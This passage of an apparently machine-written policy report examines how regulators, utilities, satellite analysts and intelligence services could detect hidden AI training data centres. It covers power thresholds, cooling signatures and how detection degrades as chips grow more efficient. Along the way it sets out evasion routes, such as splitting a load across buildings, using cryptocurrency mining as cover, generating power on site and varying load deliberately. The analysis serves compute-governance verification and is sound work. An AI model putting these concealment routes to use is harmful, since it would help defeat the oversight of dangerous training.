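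The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, wants these studies to be quicker and more consistent. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, calls for studies within 60 to 90 days. PJM operates the grid for a region of 13 states that includes northern Virginia's cluster of data centres. In November PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

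FERC also suggests that applicants describe how their load behaves and disclose any similar pending requests. Many companies complained to FERC about speculative and duplicate requests, which slow the studies and distort forecasts. A monitor who treated every request as a future data centre would investigate many sites that are never built.

The amount of power a developer requests can also be misleading. Transmission companies in the PJM region told FERC that many data centres draw far less when they open than after they expand. The request reflects what the developer hopes to build, so current use has to be measured at the meter.

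No single office holds all of these records. FERC has authority over the transmission studies, while the states regulate retail electricity sales and the siting and construction of the data centre. FERC might never learn of a small site that connects to local distribution lines.

### Texas, FERC and NERC

Texas has the highest of the main American thresholds. Its Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires standards for new or expanded connections at any site where total demand exceeds 75 MW, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. The threshold covers factories as well as data centres. A committee version of the bill, *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, also requires these customers to contribute to the cost of their connections, so there should be a record of payments.

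In March 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas published a draft of the standards, which includes financial and disclosure requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. In June it approved a new process for ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to handle electricity requests from data centres and other large users. The commission's announcement, *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026), presents the process as a way to manage rapid growth in requests while keeping the grid reliable.

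The federal proceeding started with a much lower number, 20 MW. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider rules for loads above that size, according to FERC. FERC ordered the regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their own rules instead of imposing a single national set, according to the law firm Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026).

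In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with "a peak load of 50 MW or greater" and a connection above 69 kilovolts (kV). This definition is preliminary, and PJM may propose another. Most of the comments FERC cites on the threshold recommended between 50 and 100 MW, although the Illinois attorney general supported either 20 or 50 MW. Raising the threshold from 20 to 50 MW would exclude sites in a range that is important to a monitor.

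MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has proposed classifying loads by use as well as size. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that loads above 50 MW would be classed as large, and as "computational" if they include at least 25 MW of demand from IT equipment.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, wants data centres to register with it directly. In April 2026 it proposed registering sites with as little as 1 MW of computing if they were part of a connected load of at least 20 MW at 60 kV or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). NERC (2026) then revised the proposal in response to comments.

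The August version applies to a site with "a total connected Load greater than or equal to 50 MW" at 100 kV or more. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation from the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, explains the choice. NERC expected American data centres to have 79.5 GW of load by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold would capture 86% of that load, and a 75 MW threshold would capture 80%. This is good coverage for protecting the grid, but it leaves out 11.3 GW, enough for more than 1,100 sites of 10 MW.

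The revision closed one loophole. The April version referred to a single connection point, while the August version adds up all of a site's connections. An operator could no longer avoid registration by running two 30 MW cables to one building, though it could still do so by using two buildings in different places.

Registered sites would have to supply electrical models, operating data and recordings of disturbances. NERC's definition of a computational site mentions AI training, but it also covers cryptocurrency mining and everything else data centres do, so registration would identify a site as a data centre without showing that it trained AI.

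These standards are not yet in force. In July, FERC ordered NERC to write them (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). They passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and Brinckman expects approval in early 2027.

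### What the thresholds measure

These thresholds are hard to compare with the power figures for training runs, which are averages for a whole facility. The American thresholds refer to peak demand or connected load. The table converts each threshold to an average by assuming that a site uses 60–80% of its capacity, the typical range that Epoch AI found. It also includes two European reporting thresholds, and adds 30% to the EU's to account for cooling and power conversion.

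| Rule | Threshold | What it counts | Average facility power at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW | Total demand at one site | 45–60 MW |
| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW, above 69 kV | Peak load of a new customer at one site | 30–40 MW |
| NERC's proposed registration | 50 MW, at 100 kV or more | Total connected load of a computing site | 30–40 MW |
| MISO's proposal | 50 MW, including 25 MW of IT | Whole load, then IT demand | 30–40 MW |
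| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW | Installed IT power | 0.4–0.5 MW |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | 300 kW | Connected power, without backup capacity | 0.2 MW |

None of the rules is based on how much electricity a site consumes. An operator with a 60 MW connection would be above NERC's threshold even if it used only 10 MW, while one that used a 45 MW connection at full capacity all year would be below it.

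The Texas and FERC procedures apply to new customers or larger connections, so an existing data centre could install more efficient chips and do far more computing without triggering them. A developer could also take over a closed factory that already had a large connection. The utility would know that the customer had changed, but might have no reason to do a new study.

### Reporting duties for data centres

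European rules cover much smaller sites because their purpose is to save energy. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report information such as their location, floor area, and energy and water use each year. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, passed the same year, set its threshold at 300 kW, measured by the power of the whole connection excluding redundant capacity.

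A monitor could use such reports to build a list of ordinary data centres and investigate any site missing from it. But the operators fill in the reports themselves, and the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. A government that wanted to hide a training site could place it in that category without breaking the rule. The reports also don't cover what the computers are calculating.

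American energy statisticians have had more trouble collecting this kind of data. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners, which it intended to be mandatory. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The agency had a good idea of where the mines were, but miners contested its right to ask how much electricity they used.

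### What the utility sees below the thresholds

Below these thresholds, the local utility still knows the size of the connection, the meter readings and who pays the bill. A site that draws a constant 10 MW uses 88 GWh a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $7 million, which makes the site an important customer for most utilities. A 1 MW site would pay about $700,000 a year and a 100 kW site about $70,000.

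The name on the electricity bill may not identify the developer. If a developer rents part of a building, the landlord may hold the account, and the utility then sees only the tenants' combined usage. A subsidiary with an uninformative name would also attract little attention as long as it paid on time.

The pattern of use is more revealing, because most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. Utilities measure this with the load factor:

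load factor = average power ÷ peak power

An office complex that draws 10 MW for 12 hours and 3 MW for the other 12 has a load factor of 0.65. A data centre that peaks at 10 MW and averages 9.5 MW has a load factor of 0.95. A utility with hourly readings could in an afternoon list every customer above a certain size whose load factor is at least, for example, 0.9, but it would be harder to work out what those customers are doing.

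### Other sites that never switch off

The number of candidate sites rises steeply as the load gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount because it misses many corporate and Chinese sites. For data centres above 100 kW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site counted in the first estimate, but visiting those in the second would take years. Both estimates leave out buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres.

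At 10 MW, many of the sites a data centre could be mistaken for are factories and large hospitals. At around 1 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten add cold-storage warehouses, hotels, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. By 100 kW, they see nothing in a data centre's power use that would distinguish it from the many other businesses that run day and night.

Longer records of a site's power use could rule out some other explanations, such as a cold store or a factory. A cold store uses more power in summer, while a data centre's demand changes less with the weather because most of its power goes to the computers. Many factories stop for maintenance or holidays, but a training site could stop too. An operator that knew what the utility was looking for could also vary its load on purpose, though this would leave some expensive chips idle.

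Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish from AI data centres, since they also consist of thousands of chips running constantly. The 137 known American mines have capacities of up to 500 MW. Miners may be more willing to switch off when electricity becomes expensive, because they lose only the income from those hours. An AI developer can also save a training run's progress and pause it, but has more to lose from a delay.

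Mining would therefore make a good cover story for a secret training site. It would explain the power, the heat, the fans and the guards, and the utility would have no obvious reason to doubt it. An inspector who opened a machine could quickly tell the difference, because mining chips do a single fixed calculation and can't train a model.

### Sites that make their own power

An operator can avoid the utility by generating electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and think American policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power may make it look normal.

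Many data centres already have their own generators. On 22 July 2026, nearly 3.9 GW of data centres in the PJM region unexpectedly switched to theirs after a routine disturbance on the grid. PJM (2026) calls this the largest such transfer in its history and reports effects across the whole eastern grid. Utilities and regulators would notice a sudden switch of that size, but a site that never joined the grid would cause no such disturbance.

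Some data centres fall between the two because they connect on a power plant's side of the meter. The grid operator then sees the plant deliver less electricity, rather than a new customer. FERC's proposed definition excludes these sites because FERC is dealing with them in a separate case. The Public Utility Commission of Texas has adopted a rule, *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*, for large customers that share a site with an existing plant. In both jurisdictions, the authorities would probably learn of a large arrangement of this kind because it reduces the supply available to everyone else.

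Generators that burn fuel usually need an air permit, even if they are only for backup. An application typically lists the number and size of the engines, so an outsider can estimate the site's maximum power. Permits are less useful when an operator runs its generators before getting one. At its first Memphis data centre, xAI ran gas turbines that it regarded as temporary and exempt, and the county did not issue a permit for 15 of them until July 2025.

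Fuel deliveries are harder to avoid. A diesel generator with an efficiency of 40% burns about 6,000 litres a day for each megawatt it supplies. If a tanker lorry carries 30,000 litres, the deliveries would be as follows:

| Constant power | Diesel per day | Tanker deliveries | Deliveries in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 60,000 litres | Two a day | 200 |
| 1 MW | 6,000 litres | One every five days | 20 |
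| 100 kW | 600 litres | One every 50 days | 2 |

Two fuel lorries a day would be conspicuous at an office or warehouse, but two in 100 days would not. A gas pipeline would avoid deliveries, though the gas company could see the same flat demand on its meter. Solar panels with batteries leave no fuel records, but they take up far more land. If panels average a fifth of their rated power, supplying a constant 1 MW takes at least 5 MW of panels, which would cover several hectares.

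### Why the records depend on the host state

Even cooperative utilities know less about these loads than a monitor might hope. In May 2026, NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* reported that grid companies generally lacked sufficient processes for dealing with them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the alert was to make these companies, among other things, list the data they need from such sites and study the stability of affected areas at least once a year.

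Utilities and regulators have good reason to focus on the biggest sites. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW. A 10 MW site would account for about 0.03% of that growth. It would matter to the engineer at the local substation, who would have no reason to report it more widely.

If a company hid a training run from its own government, investigators could demand all of these records. A government hiding one from other countries would control the utility, the regulator and the permit office. This is one reason utility records are much better evidence in domestic regulation than between rival powers. Scher and Thiergart assume that the most serious attempts to evade an agreement would come from well-resourced governments in this position.

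An agreement could give foreign inspectors access to the records, but national totals would not be detailed enough. On a grid that carries 100 GW and loses 5% of it in the wires, a hidden 10 MW site would add only 0.2% to the apparent losses. At a substation that serves 50 MW of customers, the same site would be a fifth of the load and easy to spot, if the inspectors could trust the meter or install their own.

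## What satellites and intelligence services notice

A government cannot count on seeing a rival's electricity records, but it can photograph the rival's territory without asking. Satellite photographs work well for finding AI data centres above 100 MW. They probably reveal most sites of about 10 MW, although only one study supports that figure. Well below 10 MW, a data centre looks like an ordinary commercial building.

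### What a photograph shows

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise sites of at least 50–100 MW from above. Most of the equipment is clear when each pixel covers 50 cm of ground or less. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. A building of that size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Backup generators look like thin boxes in regular rows. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, have large round fans on top. Air-cooled chillers have grids of smaller fans, which are distinct only when each pixel covers less than 30 cm.

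These signs vary from place to place. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors. Epoch AI finds that Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building with cables coming out of it. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors too.

Construction is easier to follow because it changes a large area of ground. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the UAE. A free satellite image with 10-metre pixels, taken the day before, shows the disturbed earth. The following April, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on could help analysts estimate how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

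Once a site is running, little changes on the outside. Vehicles in the car park suggest only that staff are there, but new equipment can still be informative. In spring 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre. The county later approved 15, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

A 10 MW site is much less visible from space. A building of 2,000 square metres, the size Koopmanschap and Barten cite for such a site, would cover 20 pixels of the free satellite image that showed Khazna's earthworks, which is enough to reveal new construction but not its purpose.

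### Working out power from fans

Epoch AI pays particular attention to cooling equipment because it gives a good idea of a site's power use, as its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is multiplication:

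IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Epoch AI then calculates facility power by adding the usual 20% or 40% for cooling and power conversion at peak.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. According to the model, their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to 212 MW.

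The method is not always so accurate. According to the manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as power calculated from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same values, so this is not an independent test.

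Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had confused air-cooled condensers with cooling towers. It now compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

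In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that it was hard to determine a site's power use, or the number and type of its chips, from satellite images. Epoch AI has since largely overcome this difficulty for power use at big sites, but not for chips. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases and the building's opening date. That method would not work for a secret site with an unknown owner.

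### Finding a site in the first place

Epoch AI has to locate a site before it can count the site's fans. It usually finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. For example, it learned about Amazon data centres in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Its researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched images of the county, where they noticed freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft data centres near one that Meta was building in Ohio.

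The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) also used images mainly to check addresses from existing records. It warns that the images can be out of date, so some new buildings may not appear.

Searching a whole country is expensive. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, a single set covering Texas would cost about $10 million, and the buyer would then have to examine all 700,000 square kilometres. A government with its own satellites wouldn't have to buy the images, but it would still have to examine them.

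On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025. Epoch AI is a small organisation and uses mostly public sources. Its estimate is a share of computing capacity, and a few enormous sites account for much of that capacity. The 96 sites in one recent version of the database averaged 157 MW of IT power.

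Much of the gap comes from Epoch AI's priorities. It concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that its database is missing many data centres below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. The database is therefore a poor guide to how many 10 MW sites a determined search would find.

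### From cooling towers to air conditioners

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training runs need less computing power and fit in smaller sites, finding existing chips in hidden sites will be the first part of an international agreement to become impractical. An agreement would also have to control the chips in known data centres and track new chips as factories make them. They expect these two tasks to remain manageable for longer, because inspectors start with chips they already know about.

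Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning depends on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 MW on H100 hardware, typically has large water-cooled chillers or a group of tall cooling towers on the ground. Such towers are economical only above 5–10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so they think a group of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would stand out.

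At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead. These are long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad, the same as those at hotels, hospitals and medium-sized offices. At 100 kW, the data centre fits in a shipping container and needs only a few outdoor condensers like those of any commercial air conditioner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that 10 MW sites are mostly detectable, that 1 MW sites are much harder to distinguish, and that 100 kW sites have no distinctive outward sign.

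Aircraft and drones would do little to change this. They can photograph the building from the side and in centimetre detail, but only from the outside. They also need access to the country's airspace, which a government with something to hide could refuse.

The case for 10 MW is a little weaker than the percentages suggest. The United States has almost six million commercial buildings, nearly all smaller than 18,500 square metres, and 3% of those is well over 100,000 buildings with a cooling tower. The towers at a 10 MW site would have to stand out by their size and position, and there might be only a few. One of Google's fans in Omaha can remove 15 MW of heat, so a 10 MW site could manage with one fan that size and a spare. Even so, an industrial cooling tower would look odd beside such a small building.

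These judgements all assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

### The evidence for the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW figure comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which distinguishes data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster.

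Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW Clymer tested or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. A perfect score means little if the sample was small. With 20 large sites, for example, a classifier that missed one in seven on average would still find all 20 about 5% of the time. Without a false-positive rate, a monitor cannot tell how many buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a real search.

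Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is a convenient round number rather than a measured limit.

Older research gives some reason to doubt that software can easily recognise cooling towers. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) trained a program to identify how power plants were cooled. It correctly identified 99% of those cooled with water from a river, lake or sea, but only 70% of those with fan-driven towers, which can resemble other structures. However, the study included only 22 examples of such towers, and image recognition has improved a lot since.

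Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their number depends on this single analysis. They say the analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but does not establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

### How false alarms multiply

As the search extends to smaller data centres, the number of buildings to check grows much faster than the number of data centres. Pilz and Heim, whose estimates Koopmanschap and Barten cite, put the worldwide total at 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low and has only a 70% chance of containing the true number. Pilz and Heim made no estimate for data centres above 1 MW, but the number must lie between 1,325 and 30,000.

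A satellite analyst has to consider every building that could be a data centre, whether or not anyone has labelled it as one. Suppose that one secret site is hidden in a region with 100,000 commercial buildings, and that they have the same cooling equipment as American buildings in general. About 3% would have a cooling tower. If one in 100 of those towers were large enough to suggest a 10 MW site, the analyst would have 30 buildings to check. Smaller sites leave many more:

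| Size of the hidden site | Equipment to look for | Share of buildings that have it | Buildings to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Large cooling towers | 0.03% (assumed) | 30 |
| 1 MW | Central chillers | 3% | 3,000 |
| 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | 43,000 |

One analyst spending an hour on each building could check the first group in a week, the second in nearly two years and the third in about 25 years. The smaller sites would also be harder to confirm, because a closer look would only show the same ordinary equipment in more detail.

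A second clue, steady power use day and night, would shorten the list. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with electricity records, if the utility will provide them. If one in 20 buildings used power this way, the 3,000 candidates would fall to 150 and the 43,000 to 2,150. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the two clues often occur in the same building. Hospitals, for instance, tend to have chillers and never close.

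### Looking for heat

All of a data centre's electricity ends up as heat, but most of that heat leaves in moving air or evaporated water. A thermal camera used to look for data centres measures the temperature of surfaces, so it mainly detects warm equipment and roofs.

In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, of a bitcoin mining company's main data centre in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu (2025), the heat of the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. SatVu did not name the company, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out that Riot Platforms owns a mine in Rockdale that uses about 700 MW.

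This is good evidence that thermal imaging can show which parts of a known site are running, but weak evidence that it can find an unknown one, because the mine uses 70 times as much power as a 10 MW site and SatVu already knew where it was. The picture was probably about two years old, although SatVu promoted it as showing activity in near real time. HotSat-1, the satellite that most likely took it, stopped working in December 2023, according to the European Space Agency (ESA).

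Other thermal satellites have much larger pixels. Those of the American Landsat satellites are 100 metres across, and Landsat returns to the same place every 16 days, as *HeatMat* (2026) notes. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has 70-metre pixels and returns every four days, according to *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026). The table shows how a 2,000-square-metre building would appear to each:

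| Instrument | Pixel width | How much of the image the building fills |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat | 100 m | A fifth of one pixel |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | Two-fifths of one pixel |
| HotSat-1 | 3.5 m | About 160 pixels |

In Landsat images, the building's warmth would blend with that of the car park and neighbouring roofs. HotSat-1 could have shown individual pieces of warm equipment, but factories and hospitals have warm equipment too.

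Thermal images taken at different times of day could help to tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. Clouds interfere with this check, because a thermal satellite looking at a cloud measures the temperature of the cloud's top instead of the ground (Alfouly, 2026, *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*).

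SatVu plans a group of ten thermal imaging satellites that could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of the replacement satellite's service in June. HotSat-2 has already taken a useful picture of another kind of site, a Cuban refinery, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026).

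Drones can also show whether a finished data centre is running. In March 2026 the monitoring company SynMax reviewed thermal evidence on a 50 MW unit in Vineland that was due to start up the previous October. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* concluded that the unit was not yet operating. This is SynMax's account of its own product, but it shows why a monitor shouldn't assume that a completed building is in use.

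*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a much stronger heat signal. The study used satellite measurements of land temperature around AI data centres. Fortune (2026) reported that it found an average rise of about 2°C around more than 6,000 data centres, with effects up to 10 km away. If that were waste heat, a monitor could look for warm patches many kilometres wide, which even Landsat could see.

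The blogger Andy Masley objects that the satellites were measuring hot buildings. A new roof in a field gets hotter in the sun than the grass it replaced, whatever the building contains, and the surrounding land doesn't warm unless people build there too. The arithmetic supports him, since a 100 MW data centre that spread all its heat evenly over a 10 km radius would add about 0.3 watts per square metre, compared with an average of nearly 200 from sunlight. A new warehouse could produce much the same signal, so the finding is of little use for detecting data centres.

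### Exhaust gases from private power plants

A data centre that burns gas to make its own electricity also gives off pollution that some satellites can measure. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) studied the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2. The team used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution over the contiguous United States every hour, and averaged its readings over two-week periods. To separate the plume from Memphis's ordinary pollution, they rotated each image to line up with the wind and subtracted readings from before the turbines arrived.

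TEMPO first detected the plume in December 2025, at about 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 kg an hour, roughly 19 times the 47 kg expected from the site's permit. Most of the turbines had no equipment for removing nitrogen oxides. TEMPO would not have detected emissions at the expected rate.

The method is therefore useful for enforcing pollution rules at enormous sites but much less useful for finding small ones. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without pollution controls emit 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 10 MW plant would emit about 9 kg an hour, a fifth of the amount that was already too small to detect.

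### Sensors, informants and purchase records

Investigators who already suspect a building can learn more by putting sensors near it. Compressors and fans make noise and vibrate the ground, and computers give off electromagnetic signals. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, since nobody could place them around every building in a country. The sensors are most helpful for underground sites, which cameras can't see. Intelligence agencies already use related methods to detect underground construction, according to Scher and Thiergart.

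Intercepting communications is not very promising, because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay on the site's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest and irregular external traffic, such as downloads of data and software.

People who work on a project can reveal that its computers are training a frontier model, which no photograph can show. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, with precedents in other fields, but are unsure how well either would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

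The number of people makes a large difference. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of people who know

The chance is 87% with 200 people, 18% with 20 and 5% with five. A carefully chosen team might be more loyal than this calculation assumes, and people who fear punishment may all stay silent. Small sites also employ fewer people, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so informants become less likely just as satellite images become less useful. But the researchers who design the model also know about it, and they may work elsewhere. Their number depends more on the difficulty of the research than on the size of the building.

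Purchase records are another source of evidence. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a system that could help detect hidden data centres and training runs. AML stands for anti-money-laundering, the checks banks use to spot suspicious payments. The post mentions a tool that Ukrainian developers made to search a government's public procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. Such a tool could find what public bodies buy openly, but would miss private and classified purchases.

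Records of chip sales cover more of the market but still leave many chips untraced. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company, and it attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to various other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that might remain untraced as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit does little to rule out smaller clusters, since one with 10,000 chips would need only about 1% of the untraced chips.

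Intelligence services can combine all of these sources, and their secret capabilities may well exceed what public evidence shows. They are also buying better equipment. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that the satellite company Hydrosat is developing high-resolution thermal imaging for government intelligence and surveillance. Sharper images would probably help most with sites of a few megawatts, where the cooling equipment may still look slightly unusual. At 100 kW there may be nothing unusual to see, so an agency would have to rely on informants, hacking or purchase records.

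Secret evidence can also be hard to use. Baker and colleagues note that other countries find it harder to check national intelligence findings than the results of an agreed inspection. A government that learned of a hidden site from a spy might be certain the site exists but unable to prove it without exposing the spy.

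## Which runs would still be noticed

With today's hardware, regulators, utilities, satellite analysts and intelligence services would probably all notice a site built for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more. If hardware were ten times as efficient, satellite analysts would probably still notice the two larger runs but might miss the smallest. If it were a hundred times as efficient, no observer would be likely to notice any of the three.

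The table compares each run's calculated power with each observer's detection level. "Likely" means that the observer would probably pick out the site as a possible data centre without a tip-off. Each run lasts 100 days and has a site to itself, and nobody tries to hide it. Some runs share a row because they need the same power.

| Facility power | Run and efficiency gain | American grid regulators (30–40 MW) | Local utility (no sharp level) | Satellite analysts (about 10 MW) | Intelligence services (no sharp level) |
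|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP today | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 116 MW | 5 × 10²⁶ today | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 23 MW | 10²⁶ today, or 10²⁷ at 10 times | Doubtful | Doubtful | Likely | Likely |
| 12 MW | 5 × 10²⁶ at 10 times | Unlikely | Doubtful | Likely | Likely |
| 2.3 MW | 10²⁶ at 10 times, or 10²⁷ at 100 times | Unlikely | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
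| 1.2 MW | 5 × 10²⁶ at 100 times | Unlikely | Doubtful | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| 0.23 MW | 10²⁶ at 100 times, or 10²⁷ at 1,000 times | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| 116 kW | 5 × 10²⁶ at 1,000 times | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| 23 kW | 10²⁶ at 1,000 times | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The cut-off is clearest for American regulators, most of whom propose a threshold of 50 MW. A run that averages 23 MW would need a connection of roughly 29–39 MW, which is below that threshold, although engineers would probably still study a new load of that size. European regulators should hear about much smaller sites. The EU's 500 kW rule would require the operator of a 1.2 MW site to report it, but a dishonest operator could fail to report it.

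The other columns draw on Koopmanschap and Barten, who rated each detection method at several site sizes. At 1 MW, they expect satellites to fail but think aircraft might still help somewhat. They rate electricity records as only partly effective at both 10 MW and 1 MW, and informants, permits and sales records as partly effective even at 100 kW. The marks at 2.3 MW are the least certain, because the classifier behind the satellite figure was tested on only four sites below 10 MW.

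The table would change a lot if operators hid their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding a deliberately hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at finding one with 10,000. If they are right, a state could hide a 12 MW site from all three, and its rivals would have to rely on informants and paperwork.

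The table also does not apply to a run inside a large, well-known site, because an outsider could easily see the site without learning anything about the run. For example, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic has about 1,037 MW of IT power, so a 23 MW run would use only about 2% of its capacity.

Some proposed limits are so low that power monitoring could not enforce them even now. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, a run draws 2.3 MW on today's hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run at that limit draws only 0.23 MW. The treaty would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 25 kW on H100 hardware. No outside observer could find clusters that small from their power use, so the treaty relies mainly on tracking chips.

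### How large a gain hides each run

Dividing a run's present power by a detection level gives the efficiency gain that would take the run below that level:

efficiency multiplier needed = present facility power ÷ detection level

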